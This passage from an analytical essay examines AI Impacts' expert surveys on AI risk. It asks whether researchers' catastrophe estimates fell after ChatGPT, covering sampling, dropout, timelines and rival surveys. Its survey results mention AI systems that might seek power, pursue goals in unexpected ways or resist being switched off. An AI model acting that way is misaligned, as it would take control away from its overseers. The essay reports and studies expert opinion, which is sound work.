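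This is the catastrophe question closest to the argument from steerable language models, because a steerable AI is one that people can control. Researchers who came to believe because of ChatGPT that control would be easy should have given lower answers than before. If many respondents did lower their answers, an equally large change in the opposite direction must have offset the decrease.

The 100-year limit made surprisingly little difference. In 2023 the mean with the limit was 14.4%, less than two points below the mean without it. Researchers may expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they may have hardly noticed the limit.

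### Whether alignment had begun to look easier

ESPAI also repeats several questions about AI safety, which are closer to the reasons people give for lowering their estimates. One set starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that when a machine pursues an objective, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He argues that the machine will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, and that the result may be terrible if people care about one of those things.

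Russell's argument is almost the opposite of what reassured people about ChatGPT, which often seems to infer what its users want even from badly worded requests. If that experience had persuaded the field, we would expect fewer researchers to call Russell's problem important and more to call it easy.

| Share of respondents who said that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
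| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| It is more valuable or much more valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Society should give AI safety research more or much more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The share who thought the problem harder than other problems was 57% in both 2022 and 2023, and the share who thought it easier went from 14% to 13%. However, the share who called it "much harder" fell from 26% to 21%, and the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%. On the general question, answers expressing the most worry also became rarer, while the middle of the group changed little.

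Researchers rated the difficulty of Russell's problem relative to other problems in AI, so a researcher could have become more optimistic about alignment without changing their answer. If language models had made all of these problems look easier, the relative rating might have stayed the same.

The answers about priority are also relative, because respondents say whether society should give safety research more priority than it currently does. If the open letters and the first moves towards regulation had already raised that priority by October 2023, a researcher who wanted "more" in both 2022 and 2023 was asking for a higher level the second time. The share wanting more rose from 68% to 70%, which is well within the margin of error and much smaller than the 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

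The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked how much of other people's concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023. The difference could be due to chance, but if many researchers had become less worried, the figure should have risen. The answers also show that a respondent can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and still think the public is worried for the wrong reasons.

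Some questions about what at least some of the leading AI systems would be like in 2043 were asked only in 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so the answers can't be compared with earlier ones. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought it likely or very likely that they would often behave in ways that surprise people. Of eleven traits, the median respondent gave only "take actions to attain power" less than an even chance. Most researchers seem to have expected AI that is hard to predict, without being convinced that it would try to take over.

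About 61% of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

### The earlier dates for HLMI

Respondents in 2023 also expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 had. Each person who answered the timing question gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. News reports usually give the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

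| Milestone | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years in the fourteen months after that. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, and found that one so large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). Of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, 21 had earlier dates than in 2022, but the average change was only one year.

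The dates are not very reliable. Respondents who named the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years put it 34 years away. The dates for machines doing every occupation, in the bottom row of the table, are about 70 years later than those for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than any one date, because both milestones moved much closer. Even the longer HLMI figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

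Earlier predicted dates for HLMI don't show whether researchers became more or less worried, because the general question assumes that HLMI will exist but doesn't specify when. A researcher could move their predicted date from 2060 to 2047 and consistently keep the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

What the two answers imply about the risk by a particular year depends on whether one uses medians or means. Take 2060, and suppose for simplicity that any catastrophe would follow soon after HLMI. In 2022 the chance of HLMI by then was 50%, so the median of 5% gives

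0.50 × 5% = 2.5%

In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which implies a chance above 50% by 2060. Their median probability that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Multiplying the two, the risk by 2060 rose above 2.5% by this calculation.

With the mean of 14%, the 2022 figure is

0.50 × 14% = 7%

In 2023 the mean was 9%, so the chance of HLMI by 2060 would have to be about 78% for the risk by 2060 to get back to 7%. If the chance was lower, the risk went down. Multiplying a group's averages is only a rough method, since people who expect HLMI soonest may also be the most or the least worried about it. Still, the same survey can support a rise or a fall, depending on which average one uses.

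The results can reasonably be read as alarming, because the 50% date went from 37 years away in 2022 to 24 in 2023, cutting the time for solving Russell's problem by about a third. People who think safety research needs time should believe that having less of it makes a bad outcome more likely. Since the median stayed at 5%, something else may have reassured them, and steerable language models are an obvious candidate. The flat median would then be evidence for the optimists, provided that respondents raised their estimates for the shorter timeline and lowered them for the reassurance.

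They may not have made either. Someone who thinks that HLMI and the automation of every job are decades apart has probably not checked their answers against each other, and may never have thought about how an earlier date affects the danger. People may also just write 5% when they think something is unlikely but too serious to put at zero. The commentary in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) calls a 5% chance of something near extinction worthy of special note, but adds that it could easily turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something".

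A commenter on the results that AI Impacts posted objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody had seen HLMI or the full automation of labour. If so, the 13-year change in the HLMI forecast is weak evidence of how near a catastrophe is. A researcher who agreed could have forecast HLMI much sooner than before without feeling any more or less afraid.

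## Whether the 2022–2023 fall was a change of mind or a change of respondents

On ESPAI's general question, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers may have changed their minds, or the 2023 survey may have had a different mix of respondents.

Some arithmetic separates the two. Divide the respondents into subgroups so that everyone belongs to exactly one, and write *s* for a subgroup's share of the respondents and *m* for its mean estimate. Then

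change in the overall mean = sum of (*s* × change in *m*) + sum of (*m* × change in *s*)

Each sum runs over all the subgroups. The plain *s* and *m* are averages of the two years' values, which makes the equation exact. The part with changes in *m* comes from changes in the subgroups' own estimates, and the part with changes in *s* is the composition effect. The same equation applies to forecasting platforms, whose users join and leave.

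Here is an invented population of worried people and others, with two ways of getting from 14% to 9%:

| | Worried: share | Worried: mean | Others: share | Others: mean | Overall mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023, if the worried lowered their estimates | 20% | 25% | 80% | 5% | 9% |
| 2023, if fewer worried people answered | 9% | 50% | 91% | 5% | 9% |

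Applying the equation to ESPAI requires each subgroup's size and mean in both years, but AI Impacts has published most of its subgroup figures for 2023 only. One can still calculate how much the sample would have to change to produce the whole fall, and judge whether a change that large is believable.

### Chance and the four new venues

Chance is the easiest explanation to dismiss. The standard error of the difference between the two tail shares is

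√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,704) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The ten-point gap is more than four times as large. If the two samples came from populations with the same tail share, a gap like this would turn up less than once in 50,000 pairs of surveys. ESPAI has many questions, and anyone who compares enough of them will eventually find a large gap by luck, but even a hundred comparisons would produce one this large less than once in 500 tries.

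The venues added in 2023 are a more serious candidate. According to Grace and colleagues, 58% of that year's participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original two. If those people had still averaged 14%, the remaining 42% would have had to average

(9 − 0.58 × 14) ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2%

It is hard to believe that authors from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, were one-seventh as worried as authors from NeurIPS. A change of venues could more easily explain the fall in the share of respondents who gave 10% or more. That would require 24% of the newcomers to have given an estimate that high, which is half the rate of the others but not absurd.

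Grace and colleagues report that the two sets of authors had very similar opinions, but their published comparison covers only when AI will reach various milestones. The two sets differ by about three months on when HLMI will arrive and by about six years on when machines will be able to do every occupation. People who agree on dates may still disagree about danger, so this is indirect evidence that the newcomers weren't unusually calm.

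### People who left before the question

In 2022, 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey, compared with 2,650 of 2,778 (95%) in 2023. If the people who quit in 2022 were mostly unworried, those who finished were more worried as a group than those who started, and some of the later fall reflects better retention.

The size of this effect depends on whether AI Impacts meant to ask everybody the general question in 2022. Grace and colleagues say it did, and the questionnaire's layout fits this, because the general question is the only block labelled "3 of 7", whereas several alternative blocks share the label "1 of 7". So most of the 179 people without an answer had left the survey, rather than been randomly assigned other questions.

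The most extreme assumption is that all 179 would have answered 0%. For a fair comparison, the table also assigns 0% to the 74 people with no answer in 2023.

| | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, those who answered | 14% | 48% |
| 2022, counting the 179 as zero | 10.6% | 36% |
| 2023, those who answered | 9% | 38% |
| 2023, counting the 74 as zero | 8.8% | 37% |

Dropout alone could therefore explain the fall in the tail share but not the fall in the mean, because the 2022 mean stays above the 2023 mean even if every missing person's estimate is set to zero.

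The assumption is also far-fetched. Only 25% of the people who did answer in 2022 gave 0%, according to AI Impacts. For the 2022 share giving 10% or more to be as low as 38%, no more than about 12 of the 179 people who dropped out (7%) could have given an answer that high, compared with 48% of those who stayed. A milder assumption is that those who dropped out were half as worried as the rest, with a mean estimate of 7%. The 2022 mean would then be 12.3%, and dropout would account for about a third of the five-point fall.

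The respondents who left may have been less worried than those who stayed. The blocks before the general question were about when HLMI would arrive and whether an "intelligence explosion" would follow, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A researcher who thinks such machines are a fantasy could well have lost patience at that point. But those blocks also required many estimates of dates and probabilities, which could have bored people of any opinion.

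### Payment, response rates and interest in the subject

AI Impacts has varied its rewards over the years, so the $50 reward in 2023 may also have changed who took part. Money can attract people who care little about the long-run future of AI, and it gives them a reason to finish the survey. If half of the 2023 respondents came only for the money and the other half still averaged 14%, those who came for the money would have had to average 4% to bring the overall average down to 9%.

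The pilot with paid and unpaid groups is too small to reliably test whether payment explains the fall. AI Impacts assigned only 1,003 addresses to each group, so even at the survey's final response rate of 15%, each would yield about 150 answers. The margin of error on the difference in tail shares would be about 11 points, which is larger than the fall itself. AI Impacts also later extended the reward to the unpaid group, which makes the groups harder to compare.

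The overall response rates were similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but this is only mildly reassuring because different kinds of people could have responded each year. In the invented population above, the worried share of respondents drops from 20% to 9%. If the population hadn't changed, worried researchers would have had to become about 60% less likely to respond, relative to everyone else. It isn't obvious why they would have lost interest in a year when AI risk was in the news. Sceptics may have become keener to respond, perhaps because the news annoyed them, but the effect would have to be very large.

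For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They found several differences:

| Group | Representation among respondents | Opinions in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same median (5%) as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
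| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | About as likely as others to give at least 5% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median of 10% on extinction among those educated there, against 5% for Europe and North America |

None of these groups is both large enough and different enough to explain the fall. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers. If their share of respondents had doubled from 5% to 10% between the rounds, and all of them had answered 0%, the overall mean would have dropped by less than a percentage point. The share of respondents from industry makes little difference, because researchers in industry and academia gave the same median. People educated in Asia gave higher answers to the extinction questions, so their under-representation slightly lowered the 2023 estimates relative to the field's. But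 this could explain the fall only if they had been much better represented in 2022.

Respondents could also select themselves by interest in the subject. In 2023, 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If that share had been twice as large in 2022, these respondents' estimates would have had to average almost 50 points higher than everyone else's for the drop in their share to lower the mean by five points.

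The figures in Grace and colleagues conflict, so it is unclear how much the interested group differed. In one table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. In another, both groups have a median of 5% for that outcome. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median cannot be 5%, so at least one of the tables is wrong. On the direct extinction questions, the medians were 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less, which is a more believable gap.

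A change in respondents could still account for nearly all of the fall, but only if several moderate effects all worked in the same direction. For example, if the people who left in 2022 were half as worried as the rest, and the newcomers in 2023 gave estimates averaging three points lower than authors from the original venues, the comparison for NeurIPS and ICML authors becomes 12.3% against 10.3%. The remaining two-point difference is about as large as the margin of error.

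### The extinction questions as a check

The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment provide a test of all these explanations together, because Grace and colleagues put them to the same respondents. If worried people had been missing from the 2023 sample, the answers to these questions should have fallen too. In the invented population, cutting the worried share from 20% to 9% lowers the average answer by five points on any question where the worried answer 50% and the others 5%. The actual change on the direct questions was −0.2 points, give or take 2.9.

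This is especially hard to explain by dropout. The extinction questions came near the end of the 2022 questionnaire, after the general question, so more people had dropped out before reaching them. If less worried respondents were more likely to drop out, the 2022 answers on extinction should have been inflated at least as much as those to the general question, and should have fallen in 2023, when nearly everyone finished.

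But a change of mind should also have lowered both kinds of answer, so the same check counts against it. Either something else raised the direct answers by about the same amount, or the cause affected only answers to the general question.

Part of the fall may come from where the general question appeared in the survey. AI Impacts lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between the rounds. In 2022, three questions about an intelligence explosion came immediately before the general question, and they got 1,096 answers from 738 respondents. In 2023 they got only 879 answers from 2,778 respondents, so most people can't have had that topic fresh in their minds. About half of the 2023 respondents had instead just rated a list of risks such as misinformation and worsening inequality.

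People who have been thinking about an explosion in technology may find extreme futures, good or bad, easier to imagine, while those who have been thinking about misinformation may have milder harms in mind. That would fit the small movement away from both extremes and the rise in the median for "on balance bad" from 10% to 15%.

This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test. AI Impacts assigned the earlier questions at random in 2023 and has published the anonymous responses, so anyone can compare the general answers of people who were asked different questions first. If the order made no difference among the 2023 respondents, it probably doesn't explain the difference between 2022 and 2023.

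AI Impacts reports that the mean for "extremely bad" was also 9% in 2016. The means for the three rounds were therefore 9%, 14% and 9%, so 2022 may have been the odd year. Steerable chatbots or a new question order could explain the fall, but not the earlier rise. An unusually worried sample in 2022 would account for both, but then it's strange that answers to the direct questions didn't fall in 2023.

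### The critics and Grace's replies

Some AI researchers object to the survey for more basic reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several of their complaints about the 2023 round:

- **Thomas Dietterich**, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some assume HLMI will exist. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.
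- **Tim van Erven**, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, which distracts from more urgent problems.
- **Margaret Mitchell**, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does with unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that respondents would be more junior people or people keen to be heard, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.
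- **Nirit Weiss-Blatt**, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She pointed out that she had written a long piece of counterarguments to the case for AI doom. She replies more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, where she argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias among respondents only to introduce bias to please the survey's funders.

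As evidence against self-selection, Grace points to the vague invitation and to how few people left once they saw the questions. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos, including that of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found similar response rates of 8–9% before reminders, though she admits this wasn't a careful experiment. She also accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much.

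Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They were unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarmed enthusiasts produced the 5% median. It does less to explain the fall between 2022 and 2023, because that fall was among the high answers and the median did not change.

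Grace's reply about dropout has a similar limit. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the 5% of people who left the 2023 survey early had all been the least worried. But dropout was a larger problem in 2022, when 27% didn't finish. Her calculation also leaves out 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. If they and the 74 later leavers had all been below 5%, only 48% of everyone who opened the survey would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and the median would have been just under 5%. That is a worst case, and most of the 492 may have left before reaching the page that mentions extinction.

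Another long-standing worry is that people write 5% when they mean something tiny. In a separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave extinction estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers showed them the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Grace adds that if a little more thought greatly lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about the subject should give much lower answers, but their answers are similar or somewhat higher.

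Grace does concede that researchers' forecasts are unreliable and that some bias from non-response may remain.

Most of these criticisms apply to the level of worry more than to the change. If slanted questions added four points in both years, the difference between the years would stay the same, and AI Impacts left out the ethics conferences in both rounds. Refusals like Dietterich's affect the comparison only if they became more or less common. If publicity around the 2022 results drove more sceptics away in 2023, the later sample would have overstated researchers' worry, and the true fall would have been larger than the measured one.

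Mitchell's point about junior researchers could matter if the mix of junior and senior respondents changed between the rounds, but the differences in opinion between seniority groups are small. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the most worried group was respondents with at least 100 citations, 62% of whom gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The least worried was those with 20 years or more in their field, at 48%. Moving a fifth of all respondents from one group to the other would change the overall share by about three percentage points.

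### Asking the same people again

The most direct way to settle the question would be to survey the 2022 respondents again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues took a similar approach before ChatGPT. For a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 round, received 84 replies, and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys.

Comparing a new sample with an old one can be misleading. The 50% date for human-level AI was 2058 among the 2016 respondents and 2060 in a new sample from 2019. Among the 49 people who answered both times, it moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people, Zhang and colleagues could not rule out chance. The new sample was also given an easier definition, under which machines had to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. Machines should meet an easier definition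 sooner, so the similar dates in the two samples may have hidden a real move towards later dates.

A similar follow-up of the 559 people who answered the general question in 2022 would produce about 134 pairs of answers at the 2019 study's 24% reply rate. If people's answers typically changed by about 15 points in either direction, the margin of error on the average change would be around 2.5 points, small enough to distinguish a five-point fall from no change.

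If the same people's mean had dropped by about five points, they would have changed their minds, or at least how they answered that question. If it had stayed at 14%, the fall must have come from a change in who responded. Some individual falls would mean little, because a person who answers 60% on a bad day will often give a lower number the next time without having learned anything. To avoid mistaking such falls for changes of mind, the comparison would have to include everyone who answered in 2022, not only the pessimists.

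Some researchers probably answered both the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Many researchers publish at NeurIPS or ICML year after year, and in 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every author from the previous year's conferences whose address it could find. The published data are anonymous, so only AI Impacts could match their answers.

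## Other surveys of AI researchers, 2019 to 2026

No team other than ESPAI's seems to have asked AI researchers the same question about catastrophe both before and after ChatGPT, which would have been another way to check ESPAI's results. In May 2023 AI Impacts knew of only six surveys of AI experts about the risks of advanced AI, and most surveys since then have asked about attitudes instead of probabilities. These surveys can still show how worried researchers were at a particular time and how much their answers depend on the question.

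### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

The closest match to ESPAI's general question comes from late 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 524 participants, 296 gave forecasts about AI progress. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three published ESPAI rounds.

Across these surveys, the median more than halved in three years and then went back up, all before ChatGPT came out. Differences between the surveys are a likelier explanation than changes in researchers' views. Zhang and colleagues used an easier definition of human-level AI, and the weaker machines that meet it would presumably be less able to wipe people out.

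Two teams surveyed much the same population and got medians three points apart, a difference that ChatGPT can't explain. If AI Impacts had found a median of 2% in 2023, many people would have attributed the lower figure to ChatGPT.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is hard to compare with an ESPAI estimate because one person may call a 1% chance plausible while another reserves the word for 20%, and because a nuclear war could kill billions without causing extinction.

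These researchers would have been ideal to ask again, because ChatGPT came out of their own field and they knew what earlier language models could do. With another 327 respondents, a change of about eight points from the 36% would have been distinguishable from chance. No later survey appears to have repeated the question.

### Professors and authors after ChatGPT

In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab questioned just over 200 computer science professors at American universities. Only about one in five expected AI to stay definitely under human control. This is compatible with the 10% median on ESPAI's loss-of-control question, because a professor who puts the chance of losing control at 10% can't honestly say that control will "definitely" last. The poll has no earlier counterpart, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had made professors more or less confident.

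A much larger survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into up to three categories each. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

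The category for existential risk is narrow, however. Four others also contain worries about advanced AI:

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The five shares add up to 12%, but the true total is lower if some answers fell into more than one category. One answer under "alignment and control" was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is "aligned with our interests", which could refer to the start of a catastrophe or to a smaller failure, such as a badly run benefits office. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in the commentary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about alignment and control than about existential risk itself.

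A person's greatest worry is also weak evidence of the probability they give to extinction. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and is certain that AI will spread election disinformation may well name disinformation. In the 2023 ESPAI round, only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 25% or more. If those were the people most likely to name extinction first, about 10% of O'Donovan's respondents should have named it. Between 3.4% and 7.4% did, depending on how many of the alignment answers count. The remaining gap is much smaller than "3% of researchers worry about extinction" suggests.

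The same goes for the 87% who told O'Donovan and colleagues that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. A researcher can think cures and cheap energy justify a 5% risk of disaster without lowering their estimate of that risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues would object to using their survey to check ESPAI. They think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. An open question lets people raise worries that aren't on a list, such as hype (5.1%), but it is a poor way to detect lowered estimates. A researcher could go from 20% to 2% after trying ChatGPT and write "misinformation" both times, or stay at 20% and switch to "jobs" because a friend had been laid off.

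Karanam suggests that the language of existential risk "seems to have caught on" beyond Silicon Valley. That may be right, but the team has no earlier survey of researchers to measure the change against.

About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most of what people can. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The sceptics were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Some researchers may therefore be calm about extinction because they don't expect the technology that would cause it, rather than because they think it would be easy to control. Faster progress would make those people more worried, which is one reason estimates might change.

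### The dispute over response rates

In the FAQ on ESPAI's methods, AI Impacts compares the two surveys and finds O'Donovan's weaker in most respects. Its main complaint is a response rate of 4%, against 15% for ESPAI in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%. Both figures come from the same 99,516 invitations:

| | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
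| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The higher figure counts everyone who began the survey. If only people who finished are counted, ESPAI's response rate for 2023 is still about 14%. AI Impacts also offered payment, while O'Donovan and colleagues did not.

AI Impacts also objects that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only those from people who had ticked a consent box, though it seems odd that more than a thousand people would answer every page without ticking it. A further complaint that the choice of people to invite was not transparent has less force against the 2026 paper. It names the four subject categories and the dates from which the team drew 165,226 authors, and says that the team chose at random which of them to invite.

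A low response rate makes a biased sample more likely, but it doesn't show which way the bias goes. People tired of hearing about extinction might have taken the survey to complain about such talk, or they might have ignored the invitation.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe three other surveys, none of which measured estimates of catastrophe. In one, 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Another, by Luye Bao and colleagues, classed 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, which fits ESPAI's finding that hope and worry often go together. The third, by the Pew Research Center, found that experts were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

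### Familiarity with safety research

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether researchers dismiss catastrophic risk because they don't know the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. In spite of the title, the survey doesn't ask for a "P(doom)". Respondents rated how well they knew various terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These four are the most relevant:

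| Statement | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

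In the first and last rows, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must think both. A headline citing only the 77% would overstate how alarmed these people were.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who were at least fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

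Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence has a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

Safety researchers may also account for much of the pattern, since they know the terms and are professionally concerned with AI's risks. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them rated the statements. If so, none of the seven agreed with the statement about the off switch, because their average rating for it was only 1.3. The group that knew about scalable oversight had perhaps 20 to 26 members. If all seven belonged to it, a little over a fifth of its other members agreed with the off-switch statement. That is closer to the 41%, and with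 so few people the rest of the gap could be chance.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether reading about safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. Field ran an experiment that could have helped settle this. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a news article that avoided the subject of extinction, and then rated the statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and a few pages are only a small part of the safety literature.

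More than a third of Field's respondents believed that AI is a controllable tool, which is close to the argument that steerable language models are reassuring. The survey had no earlier round, so it can't show whether that share had grown since ChatGPT.

### The unpublished 2024 round of ESPAI

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In July 2025 a forum user asked for recent surveys with results like those of the 2023 round (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The FAQ that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025 still listed them as "coming soon". They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026, whereas AI Impacts published the 2023 results less than three months after that survey closed. The delay isn't evidence that the estimates went up or down.

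The 2023 results are hard to interpret without the missing round. Another mean near 9% on the general question would strengthen the case that 2022 was unusual, while a return to 14% would cast doubt on the 2023 result. A mean well below 9% would suggest that researchers were still becoming less worried in the second year after ChatGPT's release.

A comparison between 2023 and 2024 should also be more reliable than the one between 2022 and 2023, if AI Impacts wrote to authors from the same six venues and again offered to pay them. Few people answered the direct question about AI advances in 2022. If as many answered it in 2024 as in 2023, the margin of error on the change in the mean would be under two percentage points.

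Researchers wrote their responses in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so even a prompt release would not have covered the last two years.

### Attempts to repeat the extinction question

On the prediction site Manifold, the creator of the question *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* promised to settle it by averaging every sound survey from that year that specifically asked about extinction caused by AI. By late January 2026, the only one found was a survey the creator had conducted in person at the ICLR conference. Its 21 respondents gave a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%.

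If those 21 answers varied as much as ESPAI's, the margin of error on the mean is about ten points either way, so the true figure for the conference could have been anywhere from 9% to 28%. One respondent answering 90% instead of 10% would have raised the mean by almost four points.

The bet also shows how comparing a mean with medians can make worry appear to have at least doubled. Its description on Manifold gives the earlier level as "around 5-10%", based on medians from the 2022 ESPAI, but the conference figure of 18.7% is a mean, as a commenter more or less pointed out. ESPAI's 2022 means ranged from 14% to about 20%, depending on the question, so the conference figure is within the earlier range.

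The 2026 Harvard event also reused ESPAI's question about future AI advances, with small changes. Kestin and Soares report that the audience's mean answer before the talk was 34 points higher than the researchers' in 2023, and they attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend. The gap is about seven times the largest fall ESPAI recorded, which is a good reason to distrust any survey of people who attended because of the subject.

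Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers can't replace a new survey of researchers because, as Kauk notes, they probably reflect published expert polls in the training data. Kauk still had to use the 2023 figures for human opinion.

In the newest survey of researchers, which Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers in the 2023 ESPAI were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so opinion may have moved towards caution, though the samples and probably the wording differ. Respondents could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, without giving a high estimate of extinction risk. Sandle presents the result as a sign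 that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but according to ESPAI's figures, it had already done so before ChatGPT came out.

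## Surveys of AI safety researchers

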